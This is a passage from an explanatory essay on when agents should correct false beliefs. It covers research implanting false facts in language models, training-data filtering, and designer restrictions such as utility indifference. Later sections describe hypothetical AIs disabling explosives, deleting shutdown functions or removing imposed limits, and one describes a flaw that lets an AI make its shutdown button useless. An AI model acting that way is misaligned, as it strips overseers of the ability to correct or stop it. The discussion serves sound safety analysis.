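An error can spread further if Mary draws several conclusions from each belief. The table shows the average number of new errors at each step, assuming each conclusion still has a 0.1 chance of inheriting the error.

| Conclusions drawn from each belief | After one step | After two steps | After three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
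| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If Mary draws fewer than ten conclusions from each belief, the errors tend to die out. If she draws more than ten, they multiply until she corrects them or has no more beliefs for them to affect. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out whether an infection will spread.

Hardly anyone draws many conclusions from the number of Jupiter's moons. But if Mary trusts the almanac, she might use it for tide times, first aid and safe food storage as well as shoe sizes. She therefore has much more reason to be right about whether the almanac is reliable than about how many moons Jupiter has. Similarly, it matters that the Helsinki controller's memory holds the right city, because the controller uses it to choose both a forecast and an electricity tariff.

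Connections between beliefs also help an agent discover its errors. Suppose each conclusion Mary draws from a false belief has a 20 per cent chance of clashing with something she later sees. If she draws ten conclusions, and the clashes are independent, she has an 89 per cent chance of noticing at least one. An isolated error does little harm, but it can last her whole life because nothing else she learns bears on it.

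A change in Mary's goals could matter more than any of these inferences. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that she will become a planetarium guide, and that getting Jupiter's moons wrong would then do 50 euros' worth of damage to her reputation. The expected loss is 50 cents, which is 25 times the expected damage to her shoes and more than the cost of looking up the answer. But if she waits until she gets the job, she will probably never have to look it up. Checking now makes sense only if she wouldn't have time later, or if her false belief would keep her from seeing that she needed to check.

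In *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, Willoughby (2022) imagines a quiz show that offers a million dollars for naming Delaware's state beverage and allows no time for research. Even if Otto had only a one in ten million chance of facing that question, knowing the answer would be worth ten cents to him.

### Whether a bare possibility is enough

The mere possibility of a benefit can also support ignoring evidence. If Mary ignores the evidence about Jupiter and ends up with the wrong shoes, she might meet her future husband in the queue to return them. *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* (Willoughby 2023) argues that Schroeder's theory therefore gives people reasons to go against their evidence as well as to follow it. Yet philosophers who think Mary has a reason to follow her evidence don't usually think she also has a reason to go against it.

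Schroeder needs to explain the difference. According to Willoughby, Schroeder's answer is that reasons people have just because they are engaged in a task carry special weight. Anyone who forms beliefs has reasons of this sort to follow the evidence, but none to go against it. Willoughby rejects this explanation and argues that it would not rescue Schroeder's theory even if it were true. If forming beliefs were enough to give Mary a reason to follow the evidence, Schroeder would not have needed the story about Jupiter and the shoes.

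The objection is stronger against Schroeder's account of what a reason is than against the 2-cent estimate. If Mary responds correctly to free evidence, Good's theorem implies that, by her own estimates, the expected benefits of learning about Jupiter are at least as great as the expected harms. But this reason to learn depends on the size of the expected gain, which can be zero. Willoughby describes a man who wants only to get through the working day and watch a television show. The man is certain, and right, that an all-powerful god will stop his beliefs from affecting either goal, so correcting them has no chance of benefiting him.

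Willoughby's own version of instrumentalism relies on following evidence being useful in many ways. He compares following evidence to looking after one's health, which helps with so many goals that a person has reason to take a walk even when they don't want to. He adds that someone who gets used to ignoring evidence on trivial matters may be unable to follow it when the stakes are high. If he is right, Mary's attitude to Jupiter could affect an important decision even if she draws no inference from one to the other.

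Many weak reasons together still don't make it worthwhile to hunt for errors, though. Ten thousand mistakes like Mary's would cost 200 euros on average, but looking up the truth about all of them would cost 2,000. Together, the reasons do support a habit of accepting evidence that turns up without a search, since this takes almost no effort each time.

### Parikh's relevance condition

Logicians who study belief revision ask how an agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. The standard rules, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, let the agent give up unrelated beliefs too. Suppose Mary believes that Jupiter has 12 moons and that the shoe shop opens at ten. When she learns that Jupiter doesn't have 12 moons, the rules let her also drop her belief about the shop.

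In 1999 the logician Rohit Parikh proposed a further condition to prevent this. Suppose that everything an agent believes follows from two sets of beliefs, A and B, which have no vocabulary in common. "Vocabulary" here means the basic statements that the agent combines with words such as "not", "or" and "if". If the agent learns something that uses only the vocabulary of A, it should revise A and leave B as it was:

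revision of (A and B) = (revision of A) and B

For example, suppose Mary believes the following:

- Jupiter has 12 moons.
- The shoe shop is open today or it is closed for stocktaking.

These beliefs contain two basic statements about the shop, linked by "or", and a separate one about Jupiter. If Mary learns that Jupiter doesn't have 12 moons, Parikh's condition requires her to leave her belief about the shop alone. If she learns that the shop isn't stocktaking, she should conclude that it is open, but she has no reason to reconsider her belief about Jupiter.

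Parikh's condition is less helpful once an error has spread. After her three inferences, Mary believes that Jupiter has 12 moons, that the almanac is accurate, that its table is right and that she takes a size 39. She also believes the links between these statements, such as "if the almanac is accurate, its table is right". In standard logic, this link follows from her belief that the table is right, so it adds no information. Her beliefs therefore divide into four separate parts, one per statement. When she learns the truth about Jupiter, the condition requires her to keep the other three beliefs, although she formed them only because of the first.

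The condition gives this result because it depends only on what Mary believes, not on why she believes it. She could avoid this result by keeping a list of her original assumptions and the links between them, and rebuilding her conclusions whenever an assumption changes. The links would then put all four statements in one part, and the condition would no longer protect her belief that she takes a size 39.

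Some beliefs can be separated from the rest. The Helsinki controller has an entry for the colour of the front door, and no rule connects it to anything else, so correcting it should leave the rest of the controller's memory unchanged. Its entry for the city, however, is connected to the forecast and the tariff. People's beliefs are harder to separate because people usually remember something about where they learned a fact, and one source may link their beliefs about many subjects.

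Suppose Mary knows nothing about Jupiter when she buys the almanac. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its editors were careful, in which case each entry is right 99 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent chance that they were careless, in which case each entry is right half the time. She is therefore about 94 per cent confident in the table of shoe sizes. When she finds out that the entry for Jupiter is wrong, the chance that the editors were careless rises to 85 per cent. Her confidence in the shoe sizes should then fall to 57 per cent because the two entries have the same editors, even though their topics are unrelated.

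A trivial error can thus be worth noticing as a sign of more serious ones. If the owner of the Helsinki house sees "Lisbon" on the controller's display, she has a reason to check whether the installer also chose the wrong type of boiler, even if she never bothers to correct the city.

### False facts implanted in language models

Researchers can test whether a false belief stays isolated more directly in a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, than in a person. They can try to give the model a single false belief and then check how its other answers change. Earlier work on "knowledge editing" mostly tested whether an altered model would repeat a new fact and draw simple logical consequences from it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) looked for deeper signs of belief.

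For each of 24 false facts, the researchers described a world in which the fact was true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, separately on each fact, using 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also tried two other methods. One was to state the fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The other was to edit the model's parameters directly.

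One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. To see how far it would spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The budget depends on how quickly ovens wear out, which depends on how hot they get. A separate model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

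Models trained on the documents, or given the false fact in their instructions, generally relied on that fact in all three kinds of task unless it was blatantly false. Direct editing usually did not have this effect. In one case, training a model on a false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers then tested whether models would abandon the false facts when challenged. They warned each model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find the mistakes in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that were given the false fact only in their instructions often abandoned it. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

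In a test of six false facts, letting Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words) hardly changed how often it relied on them. In one answer, the model wrote that people commonly recommend 350 degrees for cakes, but still chose 450. It rarely reversed a position it had taken early in its reasoning.

These experiments support Schroeder's claim that an error can affect beliefs several steps away, but they can't justify the probability of 0.1 in Mary's example. The researchers' descriptions of each false world included some of its implications, so the models may have read about some consequences instead of inferring them. Tens of thousands of documents about cakes are also a much stronger influence than one children's book.

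Other researchers have had trouble getting implanted facts to spread at all. Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Their models often recalled a false fact when asked about it directly, but did not use it when it was relevant to a task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect on a model asked to rewrite a web service. Documents that mentioned this exact kind of task worked better. Such an error is isolated in the same way as the Lisbon entry in the controller's first winter, and a slightly different task could bring it into use.

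### Plausible and blatant falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false facts by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Type of false fact | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None in the training data |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Conflicts with reports of the event but not with basic knowledge |
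| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Apparent on closer inspection |
| Blatant error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Conflicts with basic science |

Blatant errors were the hardest to implant and the easiest to dislodge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The model still had access to the true law, and the task determined which law it used.

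The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by a model's internal activity. Probes trained on general knowledge usually classified an implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant errors. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on all but one of these subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

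A probe may detect an implanted falsehood because of some oddity in the invented documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, rather than because the model disbelieves it. The researchers implanted true facts in the same way partly to guard against this.

Blatant errors may be hard to maintain because they affect so much else. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the length of the year might change too, so anyone constructing a consistent false world would have to explain why it hadn't. By contrast, Dustin Johnson could have turned down a golf tour without changing anything outside golf. Like Mary, a model is less likely to encounter evidence against an error that affects few of its other beliefs.

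### Harmless and harmful errors

A 2026 research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, compared errors harmless to users with errors that could injure them. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B about 20,000 invented documents that said Qwen3 believed something false and also gave the truth. They then asked it 16 questions four times each, half about what Qwen3 believed and half about the subject itself. They varied whether the model's instructions called it Qwen, called it Claude (a rival company's model) or gave it no name.

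When the instructions called the model Qwen, it gave the false answer moderately often if the error was harmless, such as the claim that lipoic acid plays no part in the work of a particular enzyme. The model was much less likely to give the false answer that nickel carbonyl, a toxic compound, can form only above 200 degrees, although in fact it can form at room temperature. The model was also unlikely to give false answers about diethyl ether, hydrofluoric acid or the safety of eating laundry detergent. One exception was an error about hemoglobin, which the model mostly rejected even though it seemed harmless.

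The model seemed to take more care over beliefs that mattered, but this is weak evidence that models, let alone agents in general, correct their important beliefs more readily. The harmful claims may just have been harder to believe. The researchers doubt this because earlier work had implanted much less plausible claims, but Slocum and colleagues found that plausibility made a large difference. Safety training could also have taught the model to avoid dangerous answers. And because the documents contained both the truth and the error, a model that gave the false answer might only have been playing the character the documents described.

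### Effects on unrelated subjects

Training a model on one false fact can affect its answers on logically unrelated subjects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about a different false fact. They then asked the models whether certain things were real or fictional, including real things, things from famous stories, and things the researchers had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari.

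| Things the models judged | Average probability of "real" before training | After training on one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| Real things paired with the made-up ones | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Famous fictions, such as Hogwarts | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Things the researchers made up | 0.008 | 0.343 |

The models remained confident that real things were real, but became much more likely to believe in things that nobody had heard of. A chain of inferences like Mary's can't explain this, because a false claim about a company, for example, doesn't imply that orrenite exists. Reading thousands of documents that confidently asserted something untrue seems to have made the models more credulous about unfamiliar names.

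At least some of the spread comes from training a model on many documents about one fact, whether or not the fact is true. The falsity of the documents may not contribute. Sutradhar and Roger compared the trained models with the original one, but not with models trained on as many documents about a single unfamiliar truth. The Qwen3-32B researchers found that implanting one fact made their model more confident about other facts without making it more accurate. They note that training on unfamiliar but true information can also cause a model to make things up. Slocum and colleagues had to mix in ordinary web pages and put a marker before each invented document to stop their models from bringing up the false fact in answer to unrelated questions.

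An error can also spread when a model produces new false claims to defend it. Sutradhar and Roger trained some models to accept any claim that appeared in a marked place in their instructions. One of these models was given the false claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a question mentioned that Apple's website lists the founding as 1976 in Cupertino, the model made up a 2006 rebranding campaign to explain the discrepancy.

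### Judging belief from answers

A language model may give an answer because it is following instructions or playing a role, so its answers are imperfect evidence of what it believes. Sutradhar and Roger count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true, but they acknowledge that behaviour alone can't distinguish belief from compliance.

The researchers therefore recorded whether a model mentioned that the fact came from its instructions. After training on documents about 10,000 false facts, Qwen3-8B accepted new false facts in 86 per cent of answers to simple questions, compared with 9 per cent before training. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, accepted them in about 90 per cent of answers, but did so without citing its instructions in at most 20 per cent. It seems to have been mostly following instructions. The researchers then rewarded a model for using the false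 facts without mentioning their source. Its score rose, but it could have learned to hide the source without believing the facts more deeply.

To get evidence that didn't depend on the model's answers, Sutradhar and Roger translated its internal activity into the words it most resembled and counted how many of the top ten meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The average count was 0.53 just after the original Qwen3-8B processed a false fact, and 0.01 after a true one. Models trained on a single false fact had a count of 0.01 for that fact but 0.32 for the false facts used to train other models. By this measure, each model had largely stopped treating the falsehood it was trained on as false, but still treated many others as false.

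This measure is imperfect too. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether it could predict which false facts a model would still defend after a user had told it twice that it was wrong. The model they had rewarded for hiding its source was less likely to defend facts with higher counts. The model without this extra training defended its false facts in 47 per cent of conversations, and the count didn't predict which ones it would defend.

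## Should designers restrict what an agent treats as relevant?

Agents are often poor judges of which of their beliefs matter, so a designer may be tempted to decide for them. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a robot called R1 whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come out with the battery.

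R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. Their next robot, R2D1, can label implications as irrelevant and ignore them. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications. Another bomb then goes off.

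These robots can fail without having any false beliefs. Dennett points out that R1D1 could know the exact probability of every effect of its actions and still fail. It would have to pick out the fact that the bomb will almost certainly stay on the wagon from countless others, such as that there are almost certainly no live elephants in the room.

### The frame problem

Dennett calls his robots' difficulty the frame problem, a term John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced for a narrower problem in logic. A program that reasons in standard logic can't conclude that moving a box leaves its colour unchanged unless it has a rule for that case. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a designer would need almost one such rule for every pairing of an action with a property. For a house with 20 possible actions and 500 properties, that is nearly 10,000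 rules. Researchers have more or less solved this narrower problem with logics that assume a property stays the same unless there is evidence that it has changed.

The wider problem is how an agent can act on what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) describes it as having to explain, without magic, how a system can be sensitive to relevance when relevance depends on context. For example, when a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, the relevant change is that the cup is easier to fill if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf under the cup is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard.

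Many programs use what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which is to update the facts that an action obviously changes and leave the rest alone. When the tea-making robot takes a cup from the cupboard, it records that the cup has moved. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot now falsely believes that the spoon is still in the cupboard. This does no harm until someone needs the spoon. The strategy saves effort by accepting some false beliefs, and it works well only if the facts the robot doesn't update seldom matter.

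A designer can save even more time by deciding beforehand which facts a robot should consider. Suppose R1D1 has 10,000 facts in memory and takes a hundredth of a second to check each one. Checking them all would take 100 seconds, but the bomb will go off in 60. If its designers have chosen 50 facts for it to check, it needs half a second. Dennett writes that a robot must be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and a fixed list achieves this because the robot never looks at the other 9,950 facts.

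This argument from economy assumes that the designers understand the job well enough to choose the right facts, and that the time saved outweighs the harm from occasional omissions. If their list leaves out the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, the robot will repeat R1's mistake.

### Four ways to restrict an agent

The simplest restriction is to give the agent a narrow goal. A heating controller that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees, and does so by integral control, never uses its entry for the city. The designer has given the controller no use for the entry, without removing or correcting it.

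Designers could also use what Yudkowsky (2015) calls *epistemic exclusion*, a hypothetical limit that would keep an AI from modelling some part of reality, or let it use only a restricted kind of model that is less accurate than it could be. One proposed use is the behaviorist genie, which Arbital, a wiki on AI safety, describes as an advanced AI that understands material objects and technology but can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. One version would detect when a problem was about to require a model of a mind, and switch to an approved model. Another would be an AI that can't improve itself, built from algorithms its designers understand, with human monitors approving each new subject.

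A third option is to withhold data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of language models whose parameters anyone can download and alter. They measured this knowledge with harmless questions on neighbouring topics. Using a keyword list, they flagged every training document that contained at least two suspicious terms. In the stricter version, they discarded all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage, and the researchers discarded only about 5 per cent of that stage's documents. This two-step filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

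The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining text. When the models rated each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on the filtered text did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The models trained on filtered text largely resisted relearning for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Giving the models false information about the same subjects brought no clear further benefit.

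Finally, a designer can make an agent act as if something false were true. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose makers have wired it to explosives in case it turns against them. The danger is that the AI will disable the explosives first. Suppose the explosives have a 90 per cent chance of working, and the AI expects a utility of 0 if they go off and 100 if they fail. Its expected utility is 10 if it leaves them alone, but 99 if it disables them at a loss of 1 unit of utility.

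Armstrong's proposal is to change the utility of every outcome in which the explosives go off:

new utility = old utility − expected utility if they go off + expected utility if they fail

In the example, this adds 100 to each of these outcomes. The AI now expects 100 if it leaves the explosives alone and 99 if it disables them, so it leaves them alone. It acts as if they could never go off, although it knows they probably will.

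*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a related method called "effective disbelief". The designer gives the agent a fixed reward whenever a certain event happens, whatever the agent has done. The event then can't affect the agent's choice, so the agent acts as if the event were impossible.

Take the heating controller in the town where one October night in ten is cold. Waiting costs 10 on a cold night, and preheating costs 2 on any night, so the controller waits. The owner's elderly father comes to stay, and she wants the house warm every morning. She could make the controller believe that every night will be cold. Instead, she sets the cost of all mild nights to 0, whether or not the controller preheats:

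| | Waiting | Preheating |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 2 |
| Mild nights cost 0 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Controller certain of cold | 10 | 2 |

The controller with the new costs preheats, as does the one that treats cold as certain. The figures in the second row are a tenth of those in the third, so the two controllers always make the same choice. But if the owner asks for a forecast, the controller with the new costs will still correctly report that nine nights in ten are mild.

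Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert. The robot is supposed to give wristbands at the door to people who look old enough to drink, and later serve drinks to anyone wearing one. Human staff check one person in a hundred, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they correct. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives wristbands to everyone and earns an average of 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.5 if it judged people by their looks. The designers can fix this by counting the robot's points only when staff have checked the person. The robot then behaves as if staff checked everybody, and gives wristbands and drinks only to people it thinks are old enough.

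| Restriction | Example | What the agent believes about the restricted matter |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Controller that only holds 20 degrees | Anything, true or false |
| Gap in the world model | Behaviorist genie | Only what an approved model can express |
| Withheld data | Filtered language model | Little or nothing until someone supplies the data |
| Acting as if a falsehood were true | Utility indifference | The truth |

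None of these methods requires the designer to give the agent a false belief. That is an advantage, since a false belief can spread to other subjects or mislead people who ask the agent about it.

### What designers hope to gain

Besides saving effort, a restriction can make an agent more predictable. If a controller's behaviour depends on ten yes-or-no inputs, an engineer could test all 1,024 combinations. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion. This benefit depends on the designer knowing everything the agent responds to. If the agent can infer an excluded fact from a permitted input, the tests will cover fewer situations than the engineer thinks.

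The argument for the behaviorist genie is mainly about safety. An AI with a detailed understanding of its programmers could deceive or manipulate them. It might also simulate people so thoroughly that the simulations were themselves conscious and could suffer, which Arbital calls "mindcrime". The case for a restriction rests on three premises:

1. An AI needs a detailed model of people's minds to do these things.
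2. An AI without such a model could still do work valuable enough to justify building it.
3. Designers can keep it from acquiring one.

The first premise is convincing for mindcrime but weaker for manipulation. Skinner's followers used rewards to change animals' behaviour without any theory of what the animals were thinking. Similarly, a heating controller could manipulate its owner without representing her mind, by trying out different messages asking for a higher electricity budget and continuing to use whichever worked best. A behaviorist genie would be less able to plan an elaborate deception, but its designers would still have to control what it learned from people's reactions.

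Arbital supports the second premise by citing tasks that involve only materials and technology, but describes the restriction as very severe. AI researcher Paul Christiano commented there that more urgent problems should come first because the idea seemed so unlikely to become relevant.

Privacy is another argument for restricting what an agent treats as relevant. A controller with motion sensors could record when the family is out, and a burglar who got into its memory would then know too. The owner might therefore leave out the sensors, even if they would save some electricity. This assumes that the family's privacy is worth more than the savings, and that the controller's other data don't reveal when the family is out.

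The last assumption is doubtful even for this simple machine. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room needs 4 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 degrees. A person gives off about 0.1 kilowatts, so with four people in the room the boiler has to supply only 3.6 kilowatts. The controller does not model the family or need to, but a burglar with records of the boiler's output and the weather could estimate when the house was empty.

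### Rebuilding what the designer left out

Yudkowsky's main worry about epistemic exclusion is that most facts are linked to many others. He asks how anyone could make an AI that was very good at predicting the rest of the world but didn't know, or want to know, what was in your basement. He suspects that simple attempts would produce an AI that built something that served the same purpose as a model of the basement without technically being one.

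Suppose an AI must predict the Helsinki house's daily electricity use without representing the basement, which contains a freezer that uses 1 kilowatt-hour a day. Its predictions are always 1 kilowatt-hour too low, so it adds a correction. Then the owner puts a dehumidifier next to the freezer, which uses another 3 kilowatt-hours on damp days, and the AI learns to add 3 to its correction after rain. The correction is now a fairly good model of the basement's appliances, although the AI doesn't label it as one.

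If the designer also prevents the agent from adding unexplained corrections, the agent may attribute the missing electricity to something it is allowed to represent. It could decide that the kitchen refrigerator is faulty and advise the owner to replace it. A gap in an agent's model can therefore cause a false belief about something that matters.

Yudkowsky's other example is a mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. Anyone who can add 3 + 3 + 3 and knows the rule for divisibility by nine can see that it isn't, so the mathematician would have to avoid using the rule on this number. It would also have trouble multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1. Protecting its ignorance of one fact would interfere with ordinary arithmetic.

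Some subjects are much easier to isolate. Arbital notes that an AI could probably do without a model of distant alien civilisations, because we can't see any, so leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of its model. People are harder to isolate because they affect so much of what an AI on Earth would have to predict. A behaviorist genie would need a reliable way to tell when it was modelling a person, even when it was predicting something people only partly influence. For instance, an AI that predicts traffic is modelling drivers, even if it has no category for them.

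The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that an agent doesn't always reconstruct knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. The filtered models were trained on more than 90 per cent of the original documents, including a lot of science, but did not work out the missing biology from them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. However, these were small models with modest abilities, and a model that could reason better might infer more from the same documents.

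The filtered models also did well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer with each question. A language model that can search the web could find such passages itself. A different safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material, made the models worse at using the passages. But no combination of defences stopped someone who both trained the model further and gave it the passage.

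Yudkowsky replies to the objection about linked facts that designers would have some practical reason for an exclusion, and that reason determines how good the exclusion has to be. They may not need an AI that predicts everything else perfectly while knowing nothing about the excluded subject. If the owner of the house only wants to hide what kind of equipment is in her basement, she can let the AI add only a fixed 1 kilowatt-hour a day to its estimate of her electricity use. The estimate will be 3 kilowatt-hours too low on damp days, or 30 cents' worth of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

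This reply is strongest for agents with narrow goals. A controller that only holds the room at 20 degrees works just as well without knowing about the basement, because it never has to predict the electricity bill. An excluded subject is likely to affect more of an agent's goals when the agent has many, and pursuing many long-term goals competently requires an accurate model of whatever they depend on. The designer of an agent with broad goals can still exclude some subjects and get a good enough result, but will usually have to accept worse performance on some goals.

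### Agents that undo their limits

An agent that can change its own program may have a reason to remove a restriction. A wiki entry with the same title as Armstrong's report, *Utility indifference*, gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips and whose designers have added a shutdown function. If the AI understands that the function would lead to fewer paperclips, it will want to delete it, because the designers changed its program without changing its goal.

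An AI trying to cut the electricity bill would likewise benefit from removing a rule against modelling the basement, but it has to realise this first. If nothing in its model corresponds to the basement, it sees no value in looking there, just as the controller that was certain of Lisbon saw no value in asking the owner for the right city. This protects the restriction only until the AI finds signs that something is missing, such as predictions that go wrong after every rainy day, even if it can't identify the cause.

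A thermostat won't undo its limits, because it has no plans about its own program. Some simple learning programs are nearly as easy to restrict. Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, estimates the value of each situation as if the program will always take the best action next, so the program doesn't learn to avoid situations in which people sometimes interrupt it. The wiki entry attributes this to a kind of blindness that a more general AI would probably not have. An agent with broad goals has more to gain from removing a restriction and is more likely to notice it.

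Yudkowsky says that an exclusion would last only if the AI did not want to model the excluded subject. In 2015 he wrote that nobody had investigated how to achieve this. Utility indifference has a similar aim, since it changes what the AI wants instead of adding a rule that conflicts with those wants. Armstrong warned that designers would need to take great care to preserve the indifference in an AI that improves itself.

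Other researchers later found a flaw in the proposal when applying it to a shutdown button. Suppose the AI expects a value of 100 if nobody presses the button, and its designers value a proper shutdown at 20. To make the AI indifferent, they give it a bonus of 80 if someone presses the button. Now suppose the AI deletes its shutdown function, so that pressing the button leads to a result worth 0. If the designers' formula recalculates the bonus, the bonus rises to 100. The AI expects 100 whether or not it deletes the function, so it loses nothing by making the button useless.

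Making an AI treat a probability as fixed can have even stranger effects. The wiki entry considers an AI that acts as if its shutdown button always had a 25 per cent chance of being pressed. When an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, the AI resolves to press the button if and only if the asteroid hits. It then calculates that the chance of a collision is only 25 per cent. In the same way, it could raise its calculated chance of winning the lottery to 75 per cent by resolving to press the button if and only if its ticket loses.

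Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this problem by allowing effective disbelief only for events whose probability the agent can't influence. The weather in the preheating example meets this condition. But suppose the owner had set the cost to 0 on nights when the family was away. A controller that could predict people's behaviour might let the house get so cold that the family went to a hotel. The condition is easy to meet for a controller that can only switch a boiler on and off, but it becomes harder as an agent gains more ways of affecting the world.

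### When designers are wrong about relevance

A designer can misjudge relevance just as an agent can. Dennett discusses an approach from the 1970s and 1980s in which designers gave programs descriptions of typical situations, which Marvin Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. A restaurant script, for example, might include a menu and a bill but leave out the wallpaper. Dennett thought such programs did well when events followed the script or a variation the designer had anticipated, but usually couldn't recover when events went differently. They then repeated a fixed routine, as an insect might, until a designer improved them. People also rely on stereotypes, but they can fall back on a deeper understanding when these fail.

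In *Deep Ignorance*, the designers first judged relevance with a list of words. A second program reviewed the documents the list caught in the final stage of training and cleared almost half of them as harmless. The designers chose to remove too much rather than too little, because leaving in a dangerous document seemed worse than removing a harmless one. They acknowledge that losing so much text could affect the models in ways that standard tests don't reveal. They also did not try to settle where the line between acceptable and dangerous knowledge should be, and used an existing set of test questions as their target.

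Such mistakes are less likely when the task is narrow. A chess program can safely ignore everything except the position and the clock, because the rules determine what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' complaint that classical AI succeeded only in domains of this kind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to a belief. If he is right, a designer can't write a complete list of what is relevant for an agent that must cope with whatever comes up.

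A designer might give a broad agent a separate list of what is relevant in each context. The agent would then have to recognise which context it was in, and to do that it would need to know which features of its surroundings were relevant. Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of classical AI, thought that this would lead to an endless series of contexts. McDermott answered that people often overlook relevant facts too, so a robot that sometimes does so is no worse than they are. Fodor replied that this doesn't help the designer decide what the robot should treat as relevant. McDermott's answer may be enough for a robot that makes tea, whose mistakes do little harm, but not for one that moves bombs.

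Even a good judgment of relevance can become outdated. The owner who left out the motion sensors for the sake of privacy may later want the controller to warn her if her elderly father hasn't got out of bed. How much trouble this causes depends on the kind of restriction. She can change a cost setting in a minute, but she has to buy and install a sensor. The developer of a filtered language model might have to retrain it, at great expense, to give it the knowledge the filter kept out.

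A company that keeps control of its model may have an easier option. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version connected to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use information they find in a passage. Everyone else would use the same model without the database. The company could then change who has access to the knowledge without changing the model.

The behaviorist genie's restriction would be harder to relax, because its safety is supposed to come from its poor understanding of people. Arbital acknowledges that the restriction would rule out several obvious ways of helping an AI work out what people value, even when it is only carrying out their commands. A genie that designs a bridge may never need to understand its users' minds. If its designers later ask it to settle a dispute over where the bridge should go, they will have to accept a poor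 answer or give up the restriction.
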